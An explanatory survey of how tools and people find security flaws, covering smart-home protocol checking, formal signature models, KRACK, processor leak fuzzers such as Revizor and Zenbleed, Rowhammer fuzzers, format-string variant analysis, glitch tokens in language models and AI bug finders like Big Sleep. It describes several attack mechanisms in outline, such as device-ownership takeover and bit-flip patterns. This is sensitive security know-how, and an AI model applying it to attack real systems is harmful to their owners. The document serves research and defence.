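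*Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (Fang, Liu and Xing, 2026) presents LL-Verifier, a tool that starts from a plain-English description of how a smart-home device, its app and the maker's server work together. Language models turn the description into formal rules, and a model checker searches these for violations. The tool found 30 previously unknown flaws in the products of 23 companies, and the researchers confirmed all of them on real devices. By publication, 14 companies had acknowledged the flaws and were preparing fixes.

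One flaw affected iRobot's vacuum cleaners. To register a robot, its owner presses a button on it, and the owner's app gives the robot a secret key. The robot passes this key to iRobot's server, which registers as the owner anyone who presents the same key. A guest could later press the button and supply a new key, and the server would replace the old one. After going home, the guest could send the server a reset request with the new key and remove the owner from the registration.

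People still define most of this search. They checked that the description of each rule included the event and its consequences. They also chose the attacker, which is much weaker than a Dolev-Yao attacker because it can't read or alter other people's traffic. The tool supports only two security goals, which concern remote takeover of a device's ownership and unauthorized control of the device. About 65 percent of the flaws could be checked without human help, and the models for the rest needed an average of 2.3 manual corrections.

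Fang and colleagues sort the new flaws into nine types, and the ones they explain in detail are mostly familiar access-control mistakes. Broadlink's smart plugs, for example, gave guests the same secret that proves ownership, so a guest could become the owner even after losing guest access. Philips Hue's server would issue a registration key to anyone who shared the owner's public internet address, which on a campus could be thousands of people. These flaws are instances or variants of known classes, because the usual rules about limiting and withdrawing credentials cover them. LL-Verifier's contribution is to apply those rules to many products that few specialists would have had time to model.

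### A richer model of signatures

A successful proof in the Stuttgart model excludes even attacks that nobody can yet conceive of, as Gehrke writes, but only if the model can express them. The Stuttgart group had earlier proved a corrected version of FAPI 2.0 secure, yet audience injection affected FAPI 2.0 as well. That proof had apparently left out a detail the attack depends on.

Digital signatures provide a clearer example. For years, protocol models used a single equation for checking them:

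verify(sign(*m*, *k*), *m*, pk(*k*)) = true

Here *m* is the message, *k* is the signer's secret key and pk(*k*) is the matching public key. In such a model, a signature is valid only for the message and key that produced it. Real signature schemes guarantee that nobody can forge a signature for somebody else's key, but not that an existing signature is invalid under every other key.

A toy version of the RSA scheme shows the difference. A public key consists of a modulus *n* and an exponent *e*, and a signature *s* is valid if the remainder of *s*ᵉ divided by *n* equals a number computed from the message. Suppose that number is 13, the signer's key has *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, and the signature is 7. The signature is valid because 7³ is 343, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 33. An attacker can publish a key with *n* = 55 and *e* = 3. Dividing 343 by 55 also leaves 13, so the attacker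 appears to have signed the message too.

Cryptographers described this problem in 1999. In 2015 the engineer Andrew Ayer found by hand that it could have let an attacker obtain web certificates for other people's domains under a draft of the protocol used by Let's Encrypt. Tools that relied on the single equation could not have found his attack, just as the calculator grammar could not produce an unclosed bracket.

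In 2019 Dennis Jackson and colleagues gave Tamarin several richer models of signatures. Some added equations for specific weaknesses, such as the ability to make a new key that fits an existing signature. The most general allowed a signature check to give any result that the formal definition of security did not rule out. With these models, Tamarin found new attacks on two protocols, DRKey and WS-Security, that researchers had proved secure under the older model. The attacks belonged to a known class, but Tamarin could search for them automatically only after people had described signatures more accurately.

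### KRACK

The most serious attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, was found by reading code. A device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point. After receiving the third, it installs an encryption key and sends the fourth. It then encrypts each packet using the key and a counter. No two packets may use the same key and counter value, because an eavesdropper could compare them and work out their contents.

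If the fourth handshake message is lost, the access point resends the third. While reading OpenBSD's handshake code, Mathy Vanhoef wondered what would happen if the key-installing function ran twice. He found that many devices would reinstall the same key and reset the counter, and that an attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message. He and Frank Piessens published the attack as KRACK (key reinstallation attack) and found that it also worked on several other Wi-Fi handshakes.

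In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that, in the four-message handshake, an attacker can't learn the key and both sides can be sure of each other's identity. The KRACK attack violates neither property. The proof did not model key installation, so it could not show that a device might install the same key twice. Software makers fixed the flaw by preventing reinstallation. In 2020, Cremers and colleagues used a more detailed Tamarin model, which included the counters, to prove that the corrected protocol resists such attacks.

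KRACK is more plausibly a new class of failure than any of the tool-assisted finds above. A single rule against reinstalling a key already in use prevents the whole family of attacks, which earlier defences such as long counters and authenticated handshakes don't stop. This classification is uncertain because cryptographers had long known that repeating a key and counter was dangerous, and encryption hardware that blocked such repetition would also have stopped the attacks.

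### Closer to the device

Later analyses have tried to include more of what a device does. *What a Mesh* (Metere, Lilli and colleagues, 2026) examined the login protocol of WPA3, the successor to WPA2, with two models. One, in ProVerif, covered the messages and a Dolev-Yao attacker. The other described the states inside a single device and, unlike the first, could reveal deadlocks that might make the device stop responding. The team found more than 20 undocumented problems in the standard, though not all lead to practical attacks. The standard's latest revision includes most of the team's corrections.

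The device model had no attacker, so people had to work out by hand whether each weakness was exploitable. Some of the findings were familiar. Researchers had known since 2015 about one of them, a reflection attack, in which an attacker sends a device's own messages back to it. The deadlocks resembled earlier attacks that exhaust a device's memory, but the version under study already included fixes for those attacks, so at least some of the deadlocks look like variants.

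Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved properties of the machine code for the reference implementation of Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of computer-checked proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the security goals and how the processor behaves. An agent wrote these specifications with human guidance, and experts reviewed every one. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a report that the work found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it covered. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified.

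## Automated discovery of processor leaks and Rowhammer patterns after mitigations

A processor can compute exactly what the Signal proofs assume and still reveal a program's secrets through its timing, and a memory chip can lose data that no program has overwritten. Transient-execution leaks and Rowhammer are the two main classes of such failures. People found both classes, and automated searches came later, often on hardware that already had defences.

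### Transient execution and Rowhammer

A processor often reaches a decision that depends on data still on its way from memory. To save time, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and goes back. The discarded work is called transient execution. It doesn't change the program's results, but it leaves traces in the caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. An attacker can time memory reads to work out which addresses are in a cache, and so learn about secrets the discarded work used.

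Teams at Google, universities and security companies discovered the first such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, by studying how processors work, and published them in January 2018. Spectre exploits the processor's wrong guesses about which instructions to run next. In Meltdown, an instruction reads data it isn't allowed to access and passes that data to later instructions before the processor stops it. In 2019 researchers published microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), in which a failing read picks up data that another program left in the processor's internal buffers. One defence is to clear those buffers whenever the processor switches between programs.

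Rowhammer affects memory chips, which store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away unless the chip refreshes it regularly. Accessing one row of cells repeatedly disturbs the rows nearby and can flip bits there before the next refresh, so a program can change data it has no permission to write. Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported this in 2014, after finding it in 110 of 129 memory modules they tested.

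### Leakage contracts as an oracle

A reference model misses these leaks because the results are still correct. A leakage contract is a better oracle. It might allow a program to reveal the addresses it reads and writes, for example, and anything more that an attacker can measure is then an unexpected leak. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, give a condition that can be written as:

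C(*p*, *d*) = C(*p*, *d*′) ⟹ H(*p*, *d*, *s*) = H(*p*, *d*′, *s*)

Here *p* is a program, *d* and *d*′ are two inputs, and *s* is the processor's initial internal state. C is what the contract allows an observer to see, and H is what the observer can measure on the hardware. The condition must hold for every program, pair of inputs and initial state, so one counterexample shows that the processor violates the contract.

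Suppose a program reads entry *x* of a table that starts at address 100. If *y* is less than 10, it then reads entry *y* of a second table, which starts at address 200. The contract allows the program to reveal the addresses it reads, but nothing about work the processor discards. Two inputs both have *x* = 10, but one has *y* = 20 and the other has *y* = 30. The program should skip the second read in both cases, so the contract allows an observer to see only address 110.

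If the processor wrongly guesses that *y* is less than 10, it starts the second read. The cache then holds addresses 110 and 220 for the first input, but 110 and 230 for the second. Under the contract, the two inputs should be indistinguishable, so this difference is a violation. A looser contract that also allows leaks after wrong guesses would distinguish the two inputs, so the same measurements would not violate it. Researchers can therefore add each known leak to the contract and search for others.

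The check compares contract observations only with each other, and hardware measurements only with each other. It needs an emulator to determine what the contract allows, but it doesn't need a model of the chip's internal design, which manufacturers usually keep secret.

### Early searches built from known attacks

Transynther, which Daniel Moghimi and colleagues published in 2020, searched for leaks without a contract. It mutated and recombined the building blocks of known Meltdown-style attacks, then checked whether the result leaked planted data. *ARCUS*, a review of hardware fuzzers by Krishnan Murali, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), reports that Transynther found 5,100 code snippets with MDS-style leaks in 26 hours across three Intel processors.

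Moghimi's team analysed the snippets and found that some leaked only from particular operations, such as fast string copying. They used these to develop an attack called Medusa, which recovered an encryption key. Medusa is a more selective form of MDS that clearing the buffers should also stop, so it is best graded as an instance. Transynther also produced an MDS attack that worked on Intel's Ice Lake processors, which Intel had said were unaffected. This attack is a variant because it got past a defence built into the chip.

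Osiris (2021), by Daniel Weber and colleagues, searches for new ways to observe a processor through timing. It generates three short instruction sequences. The first puts part of the processor into a known state, the second may change that state, and Osiris times the third. If the third takes a different amount of time when Osiris leaves out the second, the three sequences may be usable as a side channel.

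Osiris found four new timing channels on Intel and AMD processors in a total of about 21 days, and its developers then worked out how to use them. One involves the hardware random-number generator, which a processor's cores share. The team used it to send data between virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. The four channels are variants of timing side channels, a class known since the 1990s, but separating two programs' caches, for instance, doesn't separate their use of the random-number generator.

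### Revizor

Revizor was the first tool to test commercial processors against leakage contracts in general. It generates short random programs, runs each on many inputs, and groups the inputs that look the same under the contract. If the cache measurements within a group differ, it reports a violation. To reduce false alarms from noise, it repeats each measurement 50 times. It also swaps the positions of the two inputs whose measurements differ, to check that the inputs, rather than the processor's earlier activity, caused the difference.

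Testers can't measure anything like code coverage on a commercial chip, so Revizor guides its search by counting the patterns of neighbouring instructions it has tried, such as a read following a write to the same address. Once it has covered the patterns without finding a violation, it moves on to longer programs.

On Intel's Skylake and Coffee Lake processors, Revizor took about five minutes on average to find the branch-guessing form of Spectre, and under six to find MDS. On a chip with a hardware fix for MDS, it took under eight minutes to find a form of load value injection (LVI), in which a failing read receives a false value. Another form of Spectre, in which a read runs ahead of an earlier write, took 73 minutes. People had already found all of these attacks, so they count as instances, but the contract did not describe any of them. Oleksenko and colleagues say the search is fast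 because many different programs expose the same leak, and it has to find only one.

When the researchers set Revizor to allow the known leaks, it found a new effect. A later read that depends on the result of a division leaves a trace in the cache only if the division finishes before the processor detects its wrong prediction. The cache therefore reveals how long the division took, which depends on the numbers involved. The researchers call this a novel variant of Spectre, but existing defences stop it, and they didn't report it to Intel. It is an instance on the three-step scale.

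Another variant, a different form of the read-before-write attack, turned up when an anonymous reviewer reran one of the experiments. Intel's existing patch also stops it. A third result was more of a problem for defenders because it contradicted an assumption behind two proposed defences. Revizor showed that on Coffee Lake a write can leave a trace in the cache before the processor has confirmed it. This is also a variant, although an earlier tool, CheckMate, had predicted the effect.

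Later versions of the tool also tested instructions that fail and more kinds of arithmetic. Microsoft's *Revizor* page lists what these versions found, and the table grades those findings on the three-step scale.

| Find | What happens | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison overrun, on Intel and AMD | The processor speculatively reads past the end of a string | Variant of Spectre, since the program has no separate bounds check to protect |
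| Zero dividend injection, on Intel | A division briefly ignores the upper bits of an input and passes on a wrong result | Variant of floating-point value injection, which researchers described in 2021 |
| Divider state sampling, on AMD | Division by zero briefly returns a value that depends on an earlier division | Variant of MDS, since it needed a separate patch |
| Read-modify-write speculation | A forbidden write to read-only memory briefly picks up old data from internal buffers | Instance of MDS, since clearing the buffers removes the data |
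| Non-canonical store forwarding | A write to an invalid address fails, but a read from the matching valid address briefly receives its data | Variant of the Meltdown family |

### The AMD leaks disclosed in 2025

The first versions of Revizor ran each test inside the operating system's kernel. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* to test whether secrets leak between virtual machines, between the kernel and ordinary programs, and between one program and another. They wrote templates for switching between the two sides of each boundary, and the tool filled in random code around the switch.

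The tool tested three Intel and three AMD processors in 304 campaigns that took 88 machine-days and ran almost 30 million programs. It found all six known leaks that could occur under the conditions tested, and four new ones. It raised only two false alarms.

The two serious new leaks affected AMD's Zen 4 processor. One let a virtual machine read another's recently used data one bit at a time. The other let an ordinary program read roughly the last 32 values written to memory, even if the kernel had written them. The fuzzer produced programs whose timing depended on secret data, but it couldn't identify the cause. The researchers still didn't know the root cause of the leak between virtual machines when they wrote the paper.

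AMD worked out the mechanisms. In the first leak, the processor saves time by using a short code derived from an address to predict where in the cache the data is. If two addresses share a code, a read can appear to finish with the wrong data, and instructions that depend on the read start to run. In the second leak, a read matches an earlier write whose value isn't ready yet and receives an old value left in the same queue slot.

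AMD named these leaks transient scheduler attacks. Unlike MDS, they don't involve a failing read, which is a reason to call them a new class. The case for calling them variants of MDS is stronger, because both kinds of leak let instructions use leftover data before the processor has confirmed where it came from, and a rule against that would stop both. The researchers also chose test conditions under which at least one known leak could occur, so they were searching close to old failures.

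The other two new leaks reveal the contents of system registers that ordinary programs shouldn't be able to read. They are instances of a known Meltdown-type leak that AMD had claimed its processors were immune to. AMD doesn't plan a fix because the exposed values aren't sensitive.

Revizor is also useful for testing defences. Linux developers nearly adopted a patch for divider state sampling but replaced it because of a review by other security researchers. Tests with the extended version of Revizor found the first patch ineffective and the replacement effective.

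People have since found a variant of the AMD leaks that Revizor discovered by studying the mechanism behind those leaks. *SKYFALL* showed that the processor computes the same short address codes for physical addresses and for its own internal memory. Software with high privileges could combine this with gaps in AMD's fixes to read both data from confidential virtual machines and decrypted updates to the processor's internal code.

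### Zenbleed and GhostWrite

In July 2023, Tavis Ormandy, who also found the signature overflow in Mozilla's cryptography library, published Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors. The flaw could leak about 30 kilobytes of data a second from each core, including passwords that other programs were handling.

Ormandy's fuzzer generated random programs and made a copy of each, with barriers that force the processor to finish every instruction before starting the next. This serialised copy runs more slowly but should end with the same values in its registers, so it acts as the reference model, and any difference is a failure. To guide the search, Ormandy used the processor's performance counters, which record internal events such as wrong guesses, and kept programs that caused interesting ones.

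The mismatch came from an instruction that clears the upper part of a wide register. The processor marks that part as zero without erasing the data, and frees the storage for other uses. If the processor ran the instruction speculatively and has to undo it, it removes the mark, but by then the storage may hold another program's data, which then appears in the register. The fuzzer found a program that gave the wrong result, and Ormandy worked out the cause and developed a reliable way to leak data.

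Of the processor flaws found, Zenbleed has the best claim to be a new class. Defences against Spectre are designed to keep secrets from leaving traces in a cache, but Zenbleed puts the secret directly into an ordinary register. Clearing the buffers involved in MDS doesn't help either. In 2022 researchers had described an Intel fault, ÆPIC Leak, that also returned leftover data as a normal result, and someone who defines the class by that outcome would call Zenbleed a variant. But ÆPIC Leak came from reading part of the interrupt controller, so fixing it would not fix Zenbleed, which comes from how the processor undoes a speculative instruction.

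Ormandy chose the property that running instructions out of order must not change the result. This property is very general and isn't defined in terms of secrets, caches or any known attack. Google researchers used the same method to find Reptar, a bug disclosed in November 2023. A prefix that should have had no effect on an instruction could crash an Intel machine, even from inside a virtual machine. This class of bug is old, since Intel's Pentium had an instruction in 1997 that froze the whole computer.

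Fabian Thomas and colleagues (2024) found the GhostWrite vulnerability through differential fuzzing of chips that implement RISC-V, an open instruction set. They ran the same instruction sequences on processors from several product lines and looked for differences in the results. On T-Head's C910, certain faulty vector instructions wrote directly to physical memory and bypassed the checks that keep programs apart, so any user could overwrite any part of memory.

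Once the fuzzer had exposed the disagreement, the researchers worked out what the instructions did and used them to take over the machine. The flaw is serious, and the only remedy was to switch off the chip's vector instructions, but it belongs to a familiar class of failure, memory access without a permission check. The same search also found instruction sequences that froze two other T-Head processors. These freezes belong to the same class as the Pentium bug.

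### Searches published in 2026

Weber, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *TREVEX* that people found most transient-execution attacks manually, and that earlier tools either looked for variants of known attacks or required resources such as the chip's design files, a leakage contract or an emulator. Their tool needs none of these. It runs an attacker and a victim on two threads that share a core, and searches for data flowing where it shouldn't during transient execution.

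One of its finds is a form of floating-point value injection on AMD processors, in which a calculation briefly passes on a wrong result. The form described in 2021 needed inputs too close to zero for the normal number format. The new one works with ordinary inputs whose result is too small for that format. The researchers first reported it as a new issue, but AMD (2026) decided that it fell within the 2021 flaw and that the existing advice still applied. If AMD is right, the find is an instance of that flaw. Secwest's *TREVEX and VVI* (2026) asks whether the defences that software makers actually deployed still cover it. If they don't, it is a variant.

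Weber and colleagues also list a form of LVI on Intel, which they call a variant, and floating-point value injection on a processor from the Chinese manufacturer Zhaoxin. The Zhaoxin result is an instance on another company's chip. A related AMD flaw leaks data through the floating-point divider. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54505* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, rates it low severity. The flaw looks like a variant of the divider leak that Revizor found, since it uses a different part of the processor.

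Fuzzilicon gets better guidance by using an Intel debugging mode to record which parts of the microcode, the processor's internal instructions, each test reaches. Its oracle compares a normal run with a serialised one, much as Ormandy's did. According to Conference Intel's *Fuzzilicon* review, the tool made five new findings on Intel processors and automatically detected variants of Spectre that had previously taken manual work to find. The speculative leaks among the new findings belong to a known class.

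With Revizor, a person has to add each known leak to the contract before searching for the next. *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called MALCOS that starts with an empty contract and adds the leaks itself. For example, if copying a 0 looks different from copying a 1, but copying a 1 looks the same as copying a 2, MALCOS would add a rule that copying reveals whether the value is zero. On real x86 and ARM processors, it found instances of well-known leaks, such as those through the data cache.

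The other project, *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (Geier, Hajipour and Reineke, 2025), tests processor designs before manufacture. It simulates two copies of a processor side by side with different secrets, and favours tests that make their internal states diverge in new ways. Greater coverage led to faster discovery of leakage-contract violations in BOOM, an open-source RISC-V core vulnerable to speculative leaks.

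Reusing old tests is effective on processors, as it was for LangFuzz on JavaScript. *ReFuzz* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mutated tests from earlier RISC-V processors and found three new vulnerabilities and two functional bugs. A test that had triggered a known flaw in an older chip led to one of the vulnerabilities, which can freeze the memory system. In one functional bug, two generations of the BOOM processor sometimes counted a completed instruction twice. Ten more instructions trigger this bug on the newer generation. The paper calls these variants, but they are instances on the three-step scale because they share a cause, a two-cycle delay in updating the counter.

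### Rowhammer on protected memory

Memory makers sold DDR4 modules as protected against Rowhammer. The chips contained a defence called target row refresh, which watches for rows that a program accesses unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. The manufacturers kept its details secret.

Pietro Frigo and colleagues tested this protection with TRRespass in 2020. They first used special hardware to study several modules and found that the defence could track only a limited number of rows. Their fuzzer then tried different numbers and arrangements of rows, without needing to know how a particular module's defence worked. For a simple and reliable oracle, it wrote known data, accessed the chosen rows repeatedly, and checked whether any bits had changed. The fuzzer flipped bits on 13 of 42 modules, including some from all three major manufacturers.

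The other 29 modules may still have been vulnerable, because TRRespass only tried patterns that accessed all the chosen rows equally often. In 2021 Patrick Jattke and colleagues dropped this restriction in a fuzzer called Blacksmith, which varied how often it accessed each row, when in the cycle the accesses started, and how many times in succession it repeated them. Blacksmith flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules they tested. Most of the difference came from people widening the search space, since TRRespass could not have produced such uneven patterns however long it ran.

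Both fuzzers found Rowhammer variants that got past target row refresh, but a defence that counted every row access and refreshed the neighbouring rows in time would have stopped them.

The newer DDR5 memory was harder to attack. In 2024 Jattke's group flipped bits on only one of ten DDR5 modules. The main advance came in September 2025 with Phoenix, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google that depended on reverse engineering. They worked out when the protection in SK Hynix modules sampled memory accesses and found intervals that it monitored only lightly. They then designed two very long patterns around those gaps and a method for keeping the attack synchronized with the memory's refreshes. All 15 modules they tested were vulnerable, and the researchers gained full control of an ordinary desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds. Phoenix is also a variant of Rowhammer, but people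 found the weakness and designed the patterns.

GPUHammer (2025), from the University of Toronto, moved Rowhammer to graphics processors. The researchers worked out how an Nvidia A6000 arranges its memory and used many parallel threads to access rows fast enough to flip bits. They then searched with patterns like those of TRRespass and found eight bit flips. A single flip reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. The known patterns worked once the researchers could target the right rows, so this was a known type of failure on a new kind of hardware. Nvidia advised users to turn on error correction, an existing defence.

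### Finds made by hand

Researchers working without a fuzzer also find mostly variants. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that Training Solo, an analysis from VU Amsterdam, had led to three new classes of a Spectre attack in which the victim's own code trains the processor's guesses. On the three-step scale these are variants of Spectre, because they get around defences that separate the attacker's training from the victim. In August 2026, two MIT researchers exploited the short gap between when a processor's guessing hardware is clean and when the processor uses it. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reports that the two researchers read Linux's password file in 18 minutes. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, describes another Spectre variant that targets the compilers inside web browsers.

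A few discoveries made by hand have a stronger claim to be new classes. In 2022 Jose Vicarte and colleagues showed that Apple's M1 chip inspects data in memory and, if a value looks like an address, fetches whatever is stored there. This can reveal data that the program never used, even speculatively, so defences against transient execution don't stop it. In 2023 Haocong Luo and colleagues described RowPress, in which holding a memory row open for a long time flips nearby bits. It needs far fewer accesses than Rowhammer, so a defence that only counts accesses can miss it.

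These examples can't show whether people or fuzzers find new classes more efficiently, because nobody has recorded how much unsuccessful work went into either. They are consistent with the conclusion of Krishnan Murali and colleagues that fuzzers for processor leaks mostly find variants within known classes. The researchers attribute this to developers building the tools around templates of known attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown. They also argue that fuzzing shifts human work rather than removing it, since people still have to write the leakage models and analyse the results.

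That explanation fits Transynther very well but Revizor less well, because a contract doesn't describe an attack. Even with Revizor, though, people chose the instructions, the types of fault and the cache measurements. Zenbleed is the main exception, and the review's comparison of tools leaves out Ormandy's fuzzer, which found it. *Phantom Trails*, a search for leaks in chip designs before manufacture, also tries to do without templates. Its developers warn that templates risk overfitting a search to known vulnerabilities, so their detector looks for the leaked data itself, regardless of which side channel an attacker might use to read it.

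## Classes found by people and variants found by tools

Fuzzers began searching for new forms of Spectre and Rowhammer only after people had described the originals. Discovery in software usually follows the same order. Someone works out why one program failed and suspects that others contain the same mistake. They turn the explanation into a query, a check or a mutation rule, and a tool applies it to more code than a person could read.

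Security researchers call the search for further cases of a known flaw "variant analysis". On the three-step scale, most of the cases it finds are instances rather than variants, because the remedy for the original flaw would have prevented them too.

### Format strings, 1989 to 2007

The csh crash that Miller's group triggered in the late 1980s was a format-string bug. In C, a programmer creates this kind of bug by printing a user's name with `printf(name)` instead of `printf("%s", name)`. Both usually print the same thing, so the mistake is easy to miss. If the name contains `%x`, the function prints a number from memory that the programmer never meant to reveal. `%n` is more dangerous because it makes the function write to memory, often at an address the attacker can choose.

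In September 1999 Tymm Twillman found the mistake while auditing the file server ProFTPD and published an exploit for it. Few people took much notice until June 2000, when an exploit for another file server, WU-FTPD, gave remote attackers complete control of the machine. Researchers then started checking other programs.

The first scanners appeared the same year. They flagged printing calls whose template wasn't fixed text, so they raised false alarms when a program safely built its own templates. Umesh Shankar and colleagues at Berkeley published a more precise method in 2001. Their tool marks data from outside the program as tainted, works out which variables that data can reach, and warns only if tainted data can be used as a template.

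In 2007 Karl Chen and David Wagner reported running this kind of analysis on Debian 3.1, a Linux distribution. It could process 66 percent of the C and C++ packages and produced 1,533 warnings. They estimated that 85 percent of the warnings, about 1,300, were real bugs, although some came from copies of the same library code.

Miller's group had explained the csh crash correctly but treated it as a reliability problem. Nobody had yet realised that attackers could control such a crash, or how many other programs had the same fault. Once people knew both, tools found more than a thousand cases within a few years.

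### Writing the pattern as a query

CodeQL, GitHub's tool for this kind of search, turns a program's source code into a database of its functions, variables and calls. To find format-string bugs, a researcher writes a query that identifies where outside text enters a program and which functions print text, then searches for every path by which the outside text can be used as a template. Researchers can then run the same query on thousands of projects.

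In 2019 researchers at Semmle, the company that created CodeQL, announced 13 vulnerabilities in U-Boot, a program that starts up many embedded devices. A CodeQL query for memory copies whose length came from a network packet helped find them. Heartbleed was also caused by trusting a length supplied by an untrusted sender, so this class of vulnerability was known before the query ran.

A pattern can also come from a different program. *Stranger Strings* (2022) describes how the security company Trail of Bits started from someone else's blog post about a PHP bug. PHP had stored the length of a string as a 64-bit number, then passed it to a function that expected a signed 32-bit number. A length of 3,000,000,000 doesn't fit, and becomes −1,294,967,296. The company searched for similar conversions and found a flaw, present since 2000, in how the database SQLite formats text.

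While studying that flaw, the researchers noticed a second problem that the pattern didn't cover. The compiler had optimised code whose result the C language leaves undefined, and a single variable ended up in two forms that could disagree. The tool had led the researchers to the code, but they spotted this second pattern themselves, named it "divergent representations" and set out to search for it in other programs.

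### Tokens that a model never learned

One failure class in language models went through the same sequence in little more than a year. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping the tokens of GPT models by their embeddings when they noticed some odd strings near the centre of the set. They reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) that GPT-3 models often couldn't repeat these strings. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", one model answered "distribute". Other strings drew evasions or insults.

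This happens because developers choose the vocabulary using one collection of text and may train the model on another. SolidGoldMagikarp was the name of a Reddit user who posted constantly in a forum where people count upwards together. The name was common enough in the first collection to get its own token, but that token was so rare in the training text that the model never learned to use it.

There is a good case that glitch-token failures are a new class, because removing the unused tokens from the vocabulary, or training on them, prevents the whole family, and defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection don't prevent them. Rumbelow and Watkins used a clustering program, but they weren't searching for failures and had no oracle for this class. They recognised it because the strings looked strange.

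Sander Land and Max Bartolo automated the search in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). Their method has three steps:

1. It examines the vocabulary and sets aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce.
2. It ranks the rest by how undertrained they look. Depending on the model's design, the score is either the size of a token's embedding or how closely the token's output weights resemble those of tokens known to be unused.
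3. It takes the most suspicious 2 percent and prompts the model to repeat each one. A token counts as confirmed if the model never gives it more than a 1 percent chance of coming next.

Land and Bartolo ran the detector on many models from different developers. The last step typically confirmed 5 to 50 percent of the tokens tested, or 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary, which is 100 to 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000. All of them are instances of a known failure class, and the detector could find them with so little compute because people had already explained what makes such a token fail.

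Later tools have mostly improved detection. GlitchHunter (2024) looks for clusters of suspicious embeddings, and GlitchMiner (2024) uses the model's gradients to find tokens that make its predictions most uncertain. Also in 2024, Eugene Jang and colleagues studied tokens that contain only part of a character, which exist because many characters outside the Latin alphabet take several bytes. They suspected that these tokens depend heavily on their usual neighbours, so they joined pairs from different scripts that would almost never appear together in real text. Models often failed to repeat the resulting phrases. When the researchers split the same phrases into different tokens, Llama 3.1 failed about 90 percent less often.

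Jang's group left out tokens that looked undertrained, so a developer who had removed everything on Land and Bartolo's list would still have this problem. It is at least a variant, and could be called a separate class, since each token is well trained and only the combination is unfamiliar. Either way, people found it through a hypothesis about how tokenisation works, and none of the detectors was built to look for it.

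### The OSS-Fuzz record

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016. It has found 50,000 bugs, which makes it the largest public record of automated bug finding. In a 2021 study of 23,907 of these bugs from 316 projects, Zhen Yu Ding and Claire Le Goues found that developers often fixed them quickly but rarely requested a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability. Counting CVEs therefore misses most of what OSS-Fuzz has found.

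OSS-Fuzz labels each failure by its symptom, such as a heap buffer overflow, a use of memory after the program has freed it, a timeout, or running out of memory. These labels come from the sanitizers and the fuzzer itself, so they don't cover mechanisms that nobody has written a check for. A bad memory access that the software can't diagnose further gets the label "UNKNOWN", but its cause usually turns out to be ordinary.

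New checks have generally followed human discoveries. The Log4Shell flaw, made public in December 2021, was in Log4j, a logging library for Java. Log4j treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to look something up, which let attackers make a server fetch and run hostile code. Within days, Google and the company Code Intelligence added a check for such lookups to the Java fuzzer that OSS-Fuzz uses. Before then, OSS-Fuzz could have generated an input that triggered the flaw without flagging it.

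In 2022 Google added SystemSan to OSS-Fuzz. SystemSan reports a failure if an input makes the target run a command that the fuzzer planted. It soon found that TinyGLTF, a library for 3D models, would run commands hidden in a file name. Programmers had known about command injection for decades. OSS-Fuzz had already been running for nearly six years, but it needed a new oracle, rather than more fuzzing, to detect this class of bug.

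Google has also used language models to write harnesses. In November 2024 it reported that these harnesses had exposed 26 vulnerabilities, including an out-of-bounds memory access in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. The new harnesses reached code that the human-written ones hadn't, but they used the same oracle.

### Big Sleep and Mythos Preview

Google's AI bug finder Big Sleep began with variant analysis. SC Media's *Google’s Big Sleep LLM agent discovers exploitable bug in SQLite* traces Big Sleep to Project Naptime, an earlier framework that gave language models tools for vulnerability research. To search SQLite, the team gave the agent recent code changes with the programmers' descriptions and asked it to look for related problems that remained.

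Google Project Zero (2024) describes the result as an exploitable stack buffer underflow, in which the program writes before the start of an array. SQLite normally identifies a column by its position, but uses −1 for a special column that holds row numbers. One function didn't allow for this and used −1 as an array position. The developers fixed the bug in early October 2024, on the day they received the report. The Project Zero team then tried to find the bug again by fuzzing, but didn't find it in 150 hours of processor time.

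The agent had therefore found something that a conventional tool would probably have missed for a long time, but it belonged to a well-known class. In Miller's experiments 35 years earlier, the equation processor eqn had crashed because it used a negative number as a table position.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, had a much wider remit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects those organisations' reports. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said that it hadn't found entirely new classes of vulnerability. This is the most direct public statement on the question from people who had to fix the bugs.

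Across 21 organisations, disclosures of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities still rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that spending may explain part of the rise, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for this work and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited library that several AI scanners had already checked.

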